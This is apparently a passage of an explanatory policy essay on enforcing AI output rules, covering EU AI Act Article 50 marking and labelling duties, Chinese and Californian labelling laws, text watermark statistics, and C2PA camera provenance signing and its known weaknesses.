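# Enforcing AI rules when AI output cannot be told apart from human work

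## What an enforcer has to prove

Governments regulate the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that build it, the products they sell, and what people do with the results. Some of these rules depend on whether an AI system produced a particular text, image, recording or decision. The best-known examples are in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required companies that offer generative AI to make their systems' output detectable as artificial, and businesses that make deep fakes with AI to label them.

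AI rules are hard to enforce when AI output looks, reads and sounds like human work. A regulator may suspect that a photograph is synthetic but be unable to prove it, and the photographer may be unable to prove that it is real. People already use AI to make material for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of people without their consent. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these harms well documented but adds that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

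Many AI rules can be enforced without determining whether a person or an AI made something. A customs officer checking a crate of chips, for example, does not need to examine any AI output. Before judging whether an AI rule is wise, it helps to ask what its enforcer would have to prove.

### Terms

An item's origin is its maker, which can be an AI system, a person, or both. Detection means inferring the origin from the item itself, whether or not anyone placed a mark in it. Detectors make mistakes, so two rates are used to describe their accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of AI-made items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags.

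A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels or a slight skew in a text's choice of words, that a matching detector can read. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how it was made. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling asks providers for both and makes logging of outputs optional, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes such marks, which are signals in the content that make its origin detectable, from labels, which are notices that people can see.

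A provider develops an AI system and offers it to others, and a deployer uses one to make or publish something or to make a decision. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, a company is a provider under the AI Act even if it gives its system away. A company also becomes a provider if it retrains someone else's system and offers the result under its own name. The Act defines deployers more narrowly than everyday usage does. People acting for private purposes, such as those who post deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity, have no labelling duty. A platform that only passes on what others made is not a deployer either.

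Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run or alter them outside the developer's control. Article 50 covers AI systems released under open-source licences, but not a model published only as a component for others to build on. The Commission only encourages the makers of such models to build in marking. A user who has downloaded the parameters can often remove the code that adds the mark.

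### Three reasons for missing proof

Sometimes an item carries no usable trace of its origin. A two-line email is too short for a statistical test, and a person might have typed the same words. The Commission excludes very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, from the marking duty. In these cases an enforcer has to prove origin with other evidence, such as a provider's logs, a seized laptop or a witness.

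In other cases a mark could have settled the question, but nobody added one, or it was later lost. Discussing a draft of the Code, lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site for legal briefings, noted that metadata can vanish when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads a file, which is why the drafters also wanted watermarks that survive compression and resizing. Legislators can write rules against such gaps because they result from someone's act or omission. But an investigator cannot treat a missing mark as proof of human work, since that inference would be sound only if nearly every AI tool marked its output and nearly every mark survived.

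Better detection helps little when people and AI made an item together, because the law has to define how much AI involvement is enough. For the marking duty, the Commission treats mixed content as synthetic unless the AI did no more than standard editing or left the substance of the input largely unchanged. The deep-fake label depends on the effect on the audience, so the definition will usually cover a digitally de-aged actor but not AI colour correction. Text that informs the public on matters of public interest needs no label if a human reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore admit that a chatbot drafted an article and still be within the law. The editor's records might show whether the newspaper met those conditions, but even a perfect detector would not.

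### The sorting test

Four answers to the question "what fact must the enforcer prove?" cover nearly all AI rules.

- The origin of an item. A duty to label AI-made videos is the plain case: without proof that AI made the video, there is no breach.
- The behaviour of a system that an inspector can examine. If a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, the inspector can open a conversation and see whether it does.
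- The possession of an input or a licence. Export controls on chips work this way, as would a ban on training large models without a permit.
- A harm done by an identifiable party. Fraud, defamation and negligence all belong here, and the wrongdoer's tools are mostly beside the point.

It is more useful to sort rules by the fact an enforcer has to prove than by statute, because duties in the same article can require different proof. Under Article 50's labelling duty, someone has to establish the origin of an item already in circulation. The article's marking duty doesn't require this. An inspector can prompt the provider's system, collect the output, and check that it is marked and that a working detection tool is available to the public. The Commission treats a mark without a means of detecting it as a breach in itself.

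The burden of proof sometimes falls on providers and deployers rather than the regulator. The European Commission allows signatories of the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance by relying on the code's measures, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. Providers and deployers who choose another route have to show that their own measures are adequate.

### Enforceable and effective

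A rule is enforceable if someone can prove breaches of it, and effective if it achieves its aim. The Commission says Article 50 aims to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation and fraud, and to help people recognise AI-made content. Those aims can go unmet even when inspectors confirm that a provider complies fully, because unmarked content from other tools can spread through the same channels.

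This gap can arise even without another tool. Suppose a provider marks a video properly, a private user uploads it for fun, and the platform's software strips the mark in processing. The provider met its duty, and the user had no duty to label the video. The platform was not a deployer, so the European Commission can only "strongly" encourage it to preserve marks. Viewers see an unmarked, unlabelled deep fake, and nobody has broken Article 50, although other laws on platforms may still apply. Providers also need not use a marking technique that does not yet exist or is not technically feasible.

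Conversely, broadcasters and advertisers with reputations to protect may label their AI content because the law requires it, even where no inspector could detect a missing label. The number of fines is therefore a poor measure of whether fewer people are fooled, and a fall in fraud would not show that anyone was enforcing a labelling rule.

### A fake video of a company director

Suppose an accounts clerk receives a video in which the company's director asks for an urgent payment. The director never recorded it. The European Commission lists a much more innocent video as a deep fake, one in which a synthetic chief executive congratulates the staff on the year's results, and the definition does not depend on intent to deceive. The payment video would qualify easily. Different rules would need quite different things proved:

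- For a labelling rule, that an AI system made or altered the video, and that whoever used the system did so professionally and failed to disclose it.
- For a provider's marking duty, that the tool produces video without a working mark, which an inspector can test without ever seeing this video.
- For a chip control, that somebody supplied restricted chips to a buyer who was not allowed them.
- For a licence requirement, that a developer trained or released a model without the licence.
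- For a fraud statute, that an identified person knowingly used a false message to obtain money.
- For a damages claim, that the defendant, perhaps the fraudster and perhaps the maker of the tool, is legally responsible for causing the loss.

Only the labelling rule depends on the origin of the video, because the fraud would be the same if a lookalike actor had appeared in it. The labelling rule also adds little in this case, because enforcing it means finding the person behind the video, and once the police have found that person, they can bring a far more serious charge. The Commission counts as professional anyone who regularly gains an economic benefit from the activity, which would seem to include a habitual fraudster but perhaps not a first-time one.

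The marking duty could help the clerk directly, but only if the fraudster used a compliant tool, the mark was still intact when the content reached the clerk, and the clerk thought to check for it.

Finding the fraudster is the weak point of the fraud statute and of most damages claims. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that malicious users can hide behind anonymous accounts, foreign servers and encryption. Prosecutors then have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and plaintiffs have to prove causation. Customs records make it much easier to verify that a chip shipment crossed a border, but in this example the fact that is easier to prove is also further from the harm, because the shipment has almost nothing to do with the clerk's payment.

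### Seven stages from chips to users

Curl and Rozenshtein wrote their primer, published by the Institute for Law & AI in March 2026, for lawmakers facing many different proposals that share one name. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein ask which harm each proposal addresses, how it is designed, and which actor it targets. They divide the actors by role into seven stages, and one company can fill several. Google, for example, rents out cloud computing, supplies data through YouTube, develops models, and sells applications built on them. The primer's examples can easily be grouped by the fact an enforcer has to prove.

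| Stage | Example of a rule | Main fact to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Export controls | Where the chips went |
| Cloud computing providers | Identity checks on customers | Whether the firm made the checks |
| Data suppliers | Consent for biometric data | Whether people consented |
| Model developers | Safety tests before release | Whether the developer ran the tests |
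| Application deployers | Protective design for minors | How the product behaves |
| Platforms | Labels on synthetic posts | The origin of each post |
| End users | Liability for fraud or defamation | Who did it, and with what intent or fault |

Their "application deployers" are firms that turn models into products, many of which the AI Act would class as providers.

Curl and Rozenshtein ask three questions to judge whether a rule at any stage is enforceable. The first is whether anyone can observe compliance. A regulator can easily see whether a developer submitted a model for review before release, but it needs audits, investigations or whistleblowers to find out whether the developer's internal safety practices match its public promises. The second is who will enforce the rule, since an agency needs legal authority, technical expertise and a budget. The third is whether the penalties deter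 violations, and here they stress that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity.

Under Article 50, an enforcer can observe compliance with the marking duty, but often not with the labelling duty. Enforcers exist on paper: the European Commission names national market surveillance authorities, its own AI Office for the systems under its supervision, and the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions. *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, gives a maximum penalty of €15 million or 3% of turnover. According to the firm, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, so there can hardly be any record yet of whether the threat of fines deters violations.

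Curl and Rozenshtein think a rule that fails these questions may be worse than no rule, because it gives an illusion of oversight and burdens the people who comply while bad actors carry on.

They also argue that interventions become less precise the further upstream they are. Restricting chips can limit what anyone can build without officials having to judge particular uses. This suits the few uses that are harmful in every context, such as the production of child sexual abuse material. It is poorly suited to other harms, since whether an AI-made image is misinformation, satire or parody depends on how people distribute and receive it. Chip controls also constrain medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development. The authors accept these drawbacks in some cases, because controls at chokepoints still work when the culprits are foreign, anonymous or too numerous to pursue.

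They count only chips, cloud computing and data as upstream. For questions of proof, it makes more sense to include rules on developers and licences, since a regulator can enforce all of these before any output circulates. The criticism that upstream controls are blunt then applies to some more than others. A developer can train a video model to refuse to imitate real people without limiting its other abilities, at least until someone finds a way round the refusal. A chipmaker cannot be this selective, because a film studio that makes its star look thirty again and a fraudster who impersonates the director may run similar software on identical chips, and shipping records would not show which was which.

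## The case for marking and labelling AI output

A film studio and a fraudster may use the same video tool. If the tool marked everything it made, it would mark both of their videos, and no one would have to judge their intentions. Most current law on AI output builds on this idea. Providers mark what their systems generate, those who publish the output label it, and platforms pass this information on to viewers.

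Marking should begin with the provider, because the provider knows for certain when it generates an item that AI made it, and can easily record that fact. Anyone who comes across the item later has to trust that record or guess.

### Why a few providers might be enough

Supporters of marking argue that it can be useful without catching every fake. They say that a few large companies generate most AI content, that these companies will cooperate, and that most people who use their tools won't bother to remove a mark. A prankster who generates a picture of a flooded high street would have to look for a removal tool to hide the picture's origin. Because removing the mark is a deliberate act, the prankster would find it harder to plead ignorance afterwards.

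There is fairly good evidence that organisations are cooperating. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice had 266 names by 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, 219 had signed the section for deployers, and 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the video-avatar company Synthesia. Some go further than Europe requires. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic is marking the output of its new models everywhere it offers them, presumably because one system for all markets costs less than treating European users separately. If other providers also mark their output everywhere, the European rule will lead to a lot of marked content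 in countries that have no such rule.

*Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, by Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe (Reinisch, 2026), describes the signature as part of a policy, announced in February 2024, of identifying and labelling AI content. Meta owns both a generator and some of the largest platforms, so it can mark the content it generates and display the mark on its platforms.

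The claim about volume is harder to check. The list of signatories doesn't show what share of AI content its members produce, and some well-known names are missing from it, including the image generator Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. They can comply with the AI Act in other ways, so they may still mark their output. A handful of popular apps plausibly produce most of the AI pictures and text that ordinary people make. This is much less plausible for harmful content, because people with something to hide have the most reason to pick a tool that doesn't mark its output, such as an open-weight model with the marking code removed.

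Labels seem to matter to audiences. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises a POLITICO article in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge pointed to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. This helps the case for labelling, since labels would be pointless if nobody cared about them. But the drop in engagement also gives advertisers and publishers a commercial motive to leave labels off, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary labelling would last.

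Marking also leaves people free to make what they like. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes Article 50 as requiring openness about AI without restricting its uses. No official has to decide whether a picture is true, fair or funny. The Code is explicit that a label indicates an item's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness, and the European Commission wants platforms to judge whether content is illegal without regard to any AI label on it. This neutrality about content is probably the most attractive feature of the approach for people who worry about governments policing speech, but it also means that a label does little against an illegal image that everyone already knows is fake.

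### Article 50, duty by duty

The AI Act's transparency article contains four duties, two for providers and two for deployers.

Providers of chatbots and similar systems must design them so that people learn, at the latest when the interaction starts, that they are dealing with AI. This is not required where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission considers it obvious with computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game, but not with a robotic pet that closely resembles a live animal. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be doing so. Police may use undercover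 AI agents where a law authorises it, but an AI hotline for the public to report crimes must still disclose that it is AI.

Providers of systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video must mark the output and make it detectable. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible. The Commission interprets reliability as distinguishing the system's output from other content under normal conditions, and robustness as still doing so after ordinary alterations or deliberate attacks. The duty does not cover source code or communication between machines that no human will read.

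Light editing is also exempt. A provider need not mark text after correcting its grammar or translating it, but must mark a summary, or a paraphrase that changes the style and meaning. This distinction is hard to apply to a text generator because the same system does all of these jobs, sometimes in a single reply. Axios warned communications teams that a press release drafted by a person and only cleaned up or translated by Claude could carry an AI signature. That watermark would be evidence only that the text had passed through Claude. An investigator who treated it as proof that the text was legally synthetic would misjudge many careful human writers.

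Deployers of systems that infer people's emotions, or sort people into categories from biometric data, have to notify those exposed to them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop that would need a prominent sign because its cameras read customers' expressions to target advertisements at them. Such a system puts no output into circulation for an inspector to examine. An inspector who sees a camera and no sign has to find out what the camera's software does, which is a job for an ordinary site inspection.

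The labelling duty covers deep fakes and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers can't rely on the provider's invisible mark, because the European Commission expects people to notice the label without any tool. A deep fake can show an invented subject if that subject could plausibly exist, so a realistic invented politician counts but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Deployers also have to consider the children and elderly people who may foreseeably see the item, not only an average viewer. The rules are lighter for films and satire, where the disclosure must not spoil the work.

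The exemption for text under human review applies only if reviewers check the facts, and a spell-check doesn't count. Any substantive change that AI makes after the editor has signed off voids the exemption. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) points out that the Code requires deployers to name the person with editorial responsibility and document how they organise review, but expressly does not require a record of each review. An inspector can therefore confirm that a newspaper has a review process, but will struggle to show that nobody applied it to a particular article.

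The main weakness of the European scheme is that Article 50 places no duty on platforms. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly fills this gap. It lists prominent markings on realistic but false images, audio and video among the measures that the largest platforms may take against systemic risks. The provision applies whatever tool made the item, so a platform relying on it doesn't have to establish that AI was involved.

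### What the Code asks of providers

Six independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, which the AI Office published on 10 June 2026 after two public drafts. The experts started from the view that for most content no single marking technique meets all four legal requirements. Where one technique is not enough, signatories therefore attach signed, time-stamped metadata to the file and hide a watermark in the content. According to IPTC, the only existing technology that fits the Code's description of the metadata is C2PA, an open standard for provenance records. One technique is enough for a closed product such as a car's navigation system, provided its output can't leave the product.

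One layer is also enough for free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, because plain text cannot carry metadata. Signatories have to watermark such text if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

A simplified scheme shows why a watermark is harder to detect in short text. Before the model picks each token, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and the model picks a favoured token 60% of the time. A person writing without the key would pick one about half the time. In 200 tokens, the model's text would contain about 120 favoured tokens and a person's about 100, and only about one human text in 350 would contain at least 120 by chance. In 25 tokens, the model's text would contain about 15, and about one human text in five would contain at least that many. Real schemes are more refined, but they all need enough word choices to distinguish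 a bias from chance.

Anthropic drew criticism in August when it announced that future Claude models would watermark their text, because influencing a model's choice of words might make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. According to Uuk, who reports the exchange, Anthropic says its method adds no hidden characters and that nobody can trace the watermark to a person or a conversation. That protects users' privacy, but an investigator who finds the mark in a fraudulent letter learns only which company's model was involved, not who wrote the letter.

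Signatories must in principle let people use their detectors for free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the detector is expensive to run, but regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get unlimited free access. Anyone who checks an item can ask for a signed record of the result, with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the file. This record could matter a good deal in court because it shows what the detector found and when.

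For plain text, however, signatories may restrict the detector to verified expert users, since the results are less reliable and could mislead people. Anthropic makes its detector available to selected enterprises, among others, and plans to widen access over time. Restricting access is a sensible precaution against false accusations, but it often leaves ordinary readers, whom Article 50 is supposed to inform, unable to check a suspicious text.

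A fact-checker with an image of unknown origin must currently upload it to one provider's detector after another, which is tedious and multiplies errors. If 100 independent detectors each wrongly flagged one human-made item in 1,000, together they would wrongly flag almost one in ten. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. They can adopt a common interface that sends each query to the right detector, embed a publicly readable signpost that names the detector to use, join a shared detection service, or use another equally effective method.

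The Code lets providers keep fingerprints of their output, which are compact descriptors that can identify a picture even after someone has altered it, or log text output, but neither can replace marking. An early draft required both where necessary. Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, is also optional because the drafters judged it too immature to satisfy the law. Signatories must forbid users to tamper with metadata, but providers of open-source systems need only mention good practice in their documentation. The Code acknowledges that nobody can guarantee compliance downstream.

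### Checking a provider by sampling its output

To check whether a provider marks its output, an inspector would open ordinary accounts, preferably unannounced, and request varied outputs through each channel the provider offers. She would then run the provider's own detector on them. If 300 outputs in a row carry a readable mark, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the system's outputs lack one, as long as her sample resembles what real users ask for. Next she would run the detector on human-made material to count false positives. She would need about 3,000 clean results in a row to conclude with the same confidence that the false positive rate is below one in 1,000. Finally she would alter the marked items and test them again. The Code lists the alterations that marks should survive, including cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrase, translation into another language and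 back, and re-recording audio as it plays aloud.

Signatories have agreed to run tests of this kind themselves, before release and regularly afterwards, and to give authorities their documentation and access to their marking and detection tools on a reasoned request. Providers that haven't signed may face more requests for information and may have to compare their measures with the Code's, point by point, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Signatories to a section must accept all its commitments. The law firm Reed Smith thinks the Code carries much more weight now that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have found it adequate, although adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

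The weak point is the lack of a pass mark. The Code calls for high reliability and low error rates but gives no figures, and until recognised benchmarks appear, providers test against their own. A regulator could easily prove that a system adds no marks at all. But if the marks fail after a screenshot, the provider can reply that nothing better was technically feasible at reasonable cost, and the case becomes a dispute between experts.

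### Fines, enforcers and the first months

Since 2 December 2026, the marking duty has applied to older systems as well as new ones. Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

Also on 2 December, a ban took effect on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover. A regulator can test a "nudifying" app much as it would test for a missing watermark, by asking the app to generate a prohibited image. The penalty is more than twice as high as for a missing watermark because the ban targets the harm itself, whereas a mark on such an image would do little for the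 person in it.

The AI Office in Brussels supervises systems, such as the best-known chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most of the rest, including nearly all the deployers who must label their deep fakes, and many of these authorities are not ready. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Poland's office opened on 28 October. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, calls it the first fully formed national enforcement body in the EU. The Polish office can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches or stop using a system, and impose fines. The same report notes that the EU is still working out common technical standards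 for marking.

Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected breach, and authorities can act on their own initiative. No authority seems to have announced a sanction under Article 50 by early December, which is unsurprising given the dates. The AI Act's first enforcement test instead concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

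### China's platforms and their suspicions

China started earlier and gave platforms a much larger role. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued its labelling measures in March 2025, and these took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard.

Providers have to attach two kinds of label. The visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, and it is required where the output could mislead them, as with cloned voices and swapped faces. On an image, for example, the standard requires lettering at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. The hidden label is a metadata record that identifies the content as synthetic and names the provider. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so the hidden label is easier to lose than the two layers in the EU Code. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label,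 but the provider must then explain the user's own labelling duties and keep a log of the request for at least six months. Investigators can consult that log without needing a detector.

Platforms must check what people upload. If a file's metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the item is AI-generated. If it doesn't, but the uploader declares that AI was used, the platform tells viewers that the item may be AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it flags the item as suspected AI content. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content and check their labelling arrangements before listing it.

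The three grades are a clever way to ease the problem of proof. A European regulator who wants to fine a publisher over a missing label has to establish that AI made the item, whereas a Chinese platform only has to suspect it to flag it. The drawback is that people can have genuine photographs flagged because they look synthetic to software. The harm is mild if viewers treat a "suspected" flag as a hint, but serious if they treat it as a verdict on a journalist or a witness.

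Chinese regulators also run campaigns and publish totals. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reported that, in the first phase of a drive against the misuse of AI, the authorities had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed some 960,000 items and penalised about 3,700 accounts. The labelling measures had not yet taken effect, so these totals are little evidence of how well the measures work. In February 2026 the agency announced action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of about 540,000 items in a crackdown on unlabelled AI content. The figures show that the state can make platforms act on a large scale, but not how the platforms identified the items as AI-made or how many removals were mistakes. Without an error rate, a high total could reflect either good detection or careless deletion.

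### California, and laws on chatbots

The closest American counterpart is California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024. A 2025 amendment moved its start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg confirms that new transparency rules took effect that week in both Europe and California.

The Act covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. The Act does not cover text, so the text watermarks that appeared in August are due more to EU rules than to California's. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosures must revoke the licence within 96 hours.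 The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to check uploaded files for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. The European Commission only encourages platforms to do this. China, unlike California, requires platforms to look for AI content that carries no marks. From 2028, California will also require camera makers to offer an option to sign genuine recordings.

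Several states also have chatbot disclosure laws. Since 2019 California has banned using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026 it has also required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that users are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. New York requires a reminder every three hours for all companion chatbot users. Utah generally requires businesses to answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI.

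Officials can check compliance with the companion rules by holding a long conversation with the chatbot. The 2019 law is much harder to enforce against its targets, because a prosecutor who suspects that an account is a bot has to prove that it is, find whoever runs it, and prove that they intended to deceive. Disclosure rules of this kind bind companies that offer a chatbot under their own name, but they do very little about a bot posing as a romantic interest on a dating app.

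### Which duties need a detector

All these duties divide according to whether an enforcer can create the evidence or has to find it.

| Duty | Who must comply | How an enforcer can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU, California: hidden marks | Provider | Generate samples and run the detector |
| China: visible and hidden labels | Provider | Generate samples and inspect them |
| EU, US states: chatbot disclosure | Provider or operator | Start a conversation |
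| EU: notice of emotion recognition | Deployer | Inspect the premises and the system |
| China, California from 2027: showing marks on uploads | Platform | Upload marked test files |
| China: flagging suspected AI content | Platform | Upload unmarked test files, then judge the errors |
| EU: labels on deep fakes and public-interest text | Deployer | Establish the origin of a published item |
| China: declaring AI content when posting | User | Establish the origin of a published item |

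Only the duties in the last two rows can't be checked without evidence about an item somebody else made. Legislators seem to prefer this kind of duty, even though breaches are the hardest to prove. In a study of 43 legislative documents, Fábrega and colleagues counted 14 that place marking duties on providers and 26 that place disclosure duties on users. There is a good reason for this preference, since the publisher decides whether to deceive anyone, and a provider doesn't know whether a picture will end up in a satirical magazine or a news report.

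Supporters of marking reasonably reply that the duties on providers help to enforce the duties on publishers. If a news site runs an unlabelled deep fake and the watermark is still readable, a regulator can run the provider's detector, download the signed result and have strong evidence of origin without forensic guesswork. A platform can use the same signal to add the label that the publisher left off. This works against any publisher who used a tool that marks its output and left the mark in place, mostly people who were careless or didn't know the rule.

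## The case for proving what is genuine

Because determined deceivers can avoid the marks that AI providers add to output, some researchers, human rights groups and camera makers would reverse the burden of proof. Honest people would certify real recordings and accounts, and everyone would treat the rest as unverified. Investigators would no longer need to show that a video came from an AI system, because anyone who wanted others to believe the video would have to show its origin.

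Courts already work roughly like this. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party who offers a video to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, 2026). The threshold is low, and the judge or jury then decides how much weight the video deserves. Supporters of the reversal want newsrooms, banks and social media users to require proof too, and stronger proof than a witness's word.

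### Why it might outlast detection

One argument for proving what is genuine is that a photographer wants to keep the signature on a real picture, while someone passing off a synthetic picture as real wants to remove its AI mark. Demand for such proof is older than generative AI. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that his human rights organisation, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy photos and video about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake.

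The other argument is mathematical. To forge a digital signature without the secret key, an attacker must solve a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method, and better image generators do not make that problem easier. A detector, by contrast, looks for traces that the next generator may not leave. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, argues that as detectors improve and people trust them more, each miss does more damage. The study expects synthetic media to overtake authentic media and makes "certifying reality itself" a priority. Microsoft co-founded the coalition behind the C2PA standard, so it has a stake in this conclusion.

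The mathematical argument covers AI that makes better pictures, but not AI that finds software flaws, which could help an attacker steal a key or trick the device that holds it.

### From the shutter to the viewer

Most cameras that sign photographs use C2PA. In simplified form, the process works as follows.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the camera and issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to one of its devices.
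2. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera computes a hash of the image. This is a short string of characters that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed even one pixel.
3. The camera writes a record, which C2PA calls a manifest, containing the hash and claims such as the time and the camera model. It signs the record with its secret key.
4. If the photographer later crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the program adds a record of the change and signs it with its own key. The history grows with each edit.
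5. The viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted signers.

If the checks succeed, the viewer knows whose key signed the picture and that nobody has altered it since the last signature. *Signing Right Away* (2025), a proposed design for cameras, would add a statement about how securely the device handled the image between the sensor and the signature. Its output is in C2PA format, so existing C2PA viewers could read it.

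A screenshot does not carry over the original's signed record. A watermark can lead the viewer's software to a stored copy of the record, but the screenshot's hash will not match it. Young and colleagues consider this a low-confidence result, useful to forensic investigators but unsuitable for display to the public. Of the 60 combinations of signature, watermark and fingerprint results they examined, only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 required an exact match with a signed record.

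Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA signing, the M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon, Canon, Sony and Google have since released devices that sign photos. In September 2026 Apple (2026) introduced a rival design called Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. A phone's software heavily processes what the sensor records, so Apple argues that a trustworthy certificate has to cover both the sensor data and the processing. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the pixel data immediately after capture. Apple's servers then develop the picture and add Apple's signature. Apple objects that a failure at any point in C2PA's chain of edits can go unnoticed, and its own mode certifies a single image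 instead of a history of edits.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A forger can generate a picture, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor with a signing camera. The photograph will pass every check, because the camera did capture what was in front of it. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's mode. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional, not a flat screen, but it covers only still images. Even a perfect depth check could not expose a staged scene. If a lookalike actor played the company director in front of a signing video camera, the accounts clerk would receive a fraudulent video with a valid signature.

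The claims in the record may also be false. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed them since a particular key signed them, not that they were true when signed. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) centres its analysis on this distinction.

The argument from incentives is weaker here because it assumes the person holding the camera is honest. Forgers can buy cameras too, so the device has to protect its key from its own owner. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results and that makers need to build secure hardware into it. Current phones are better suited to this than personal computers, whose owners can usually replace any software, including the signing program.

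*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) tested how C2PA performs in practice and found serious faults. Adam Horshack had already shown how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, yet months later Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature while another tool rejected it. Neither tool reported the revocation, and the standard does not require tools to check for it. The researchers also replaced a file's timestamp and changed the location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and the checking tools flagged neither change.

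Signatures can also expire. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The coalition adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026 but none of the others in April. Stricter checking could fix most of these faults, but not the problem of the photographed monitor.

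### Proving that an account belongs to a person

The same approach can apply to accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to show online services that they are human without revealing anything else about themselves. Adler and colleagues point out that detecting AI content would miss some deception entirely. For example, someone could run many fake accounts that only repost what real people have written.

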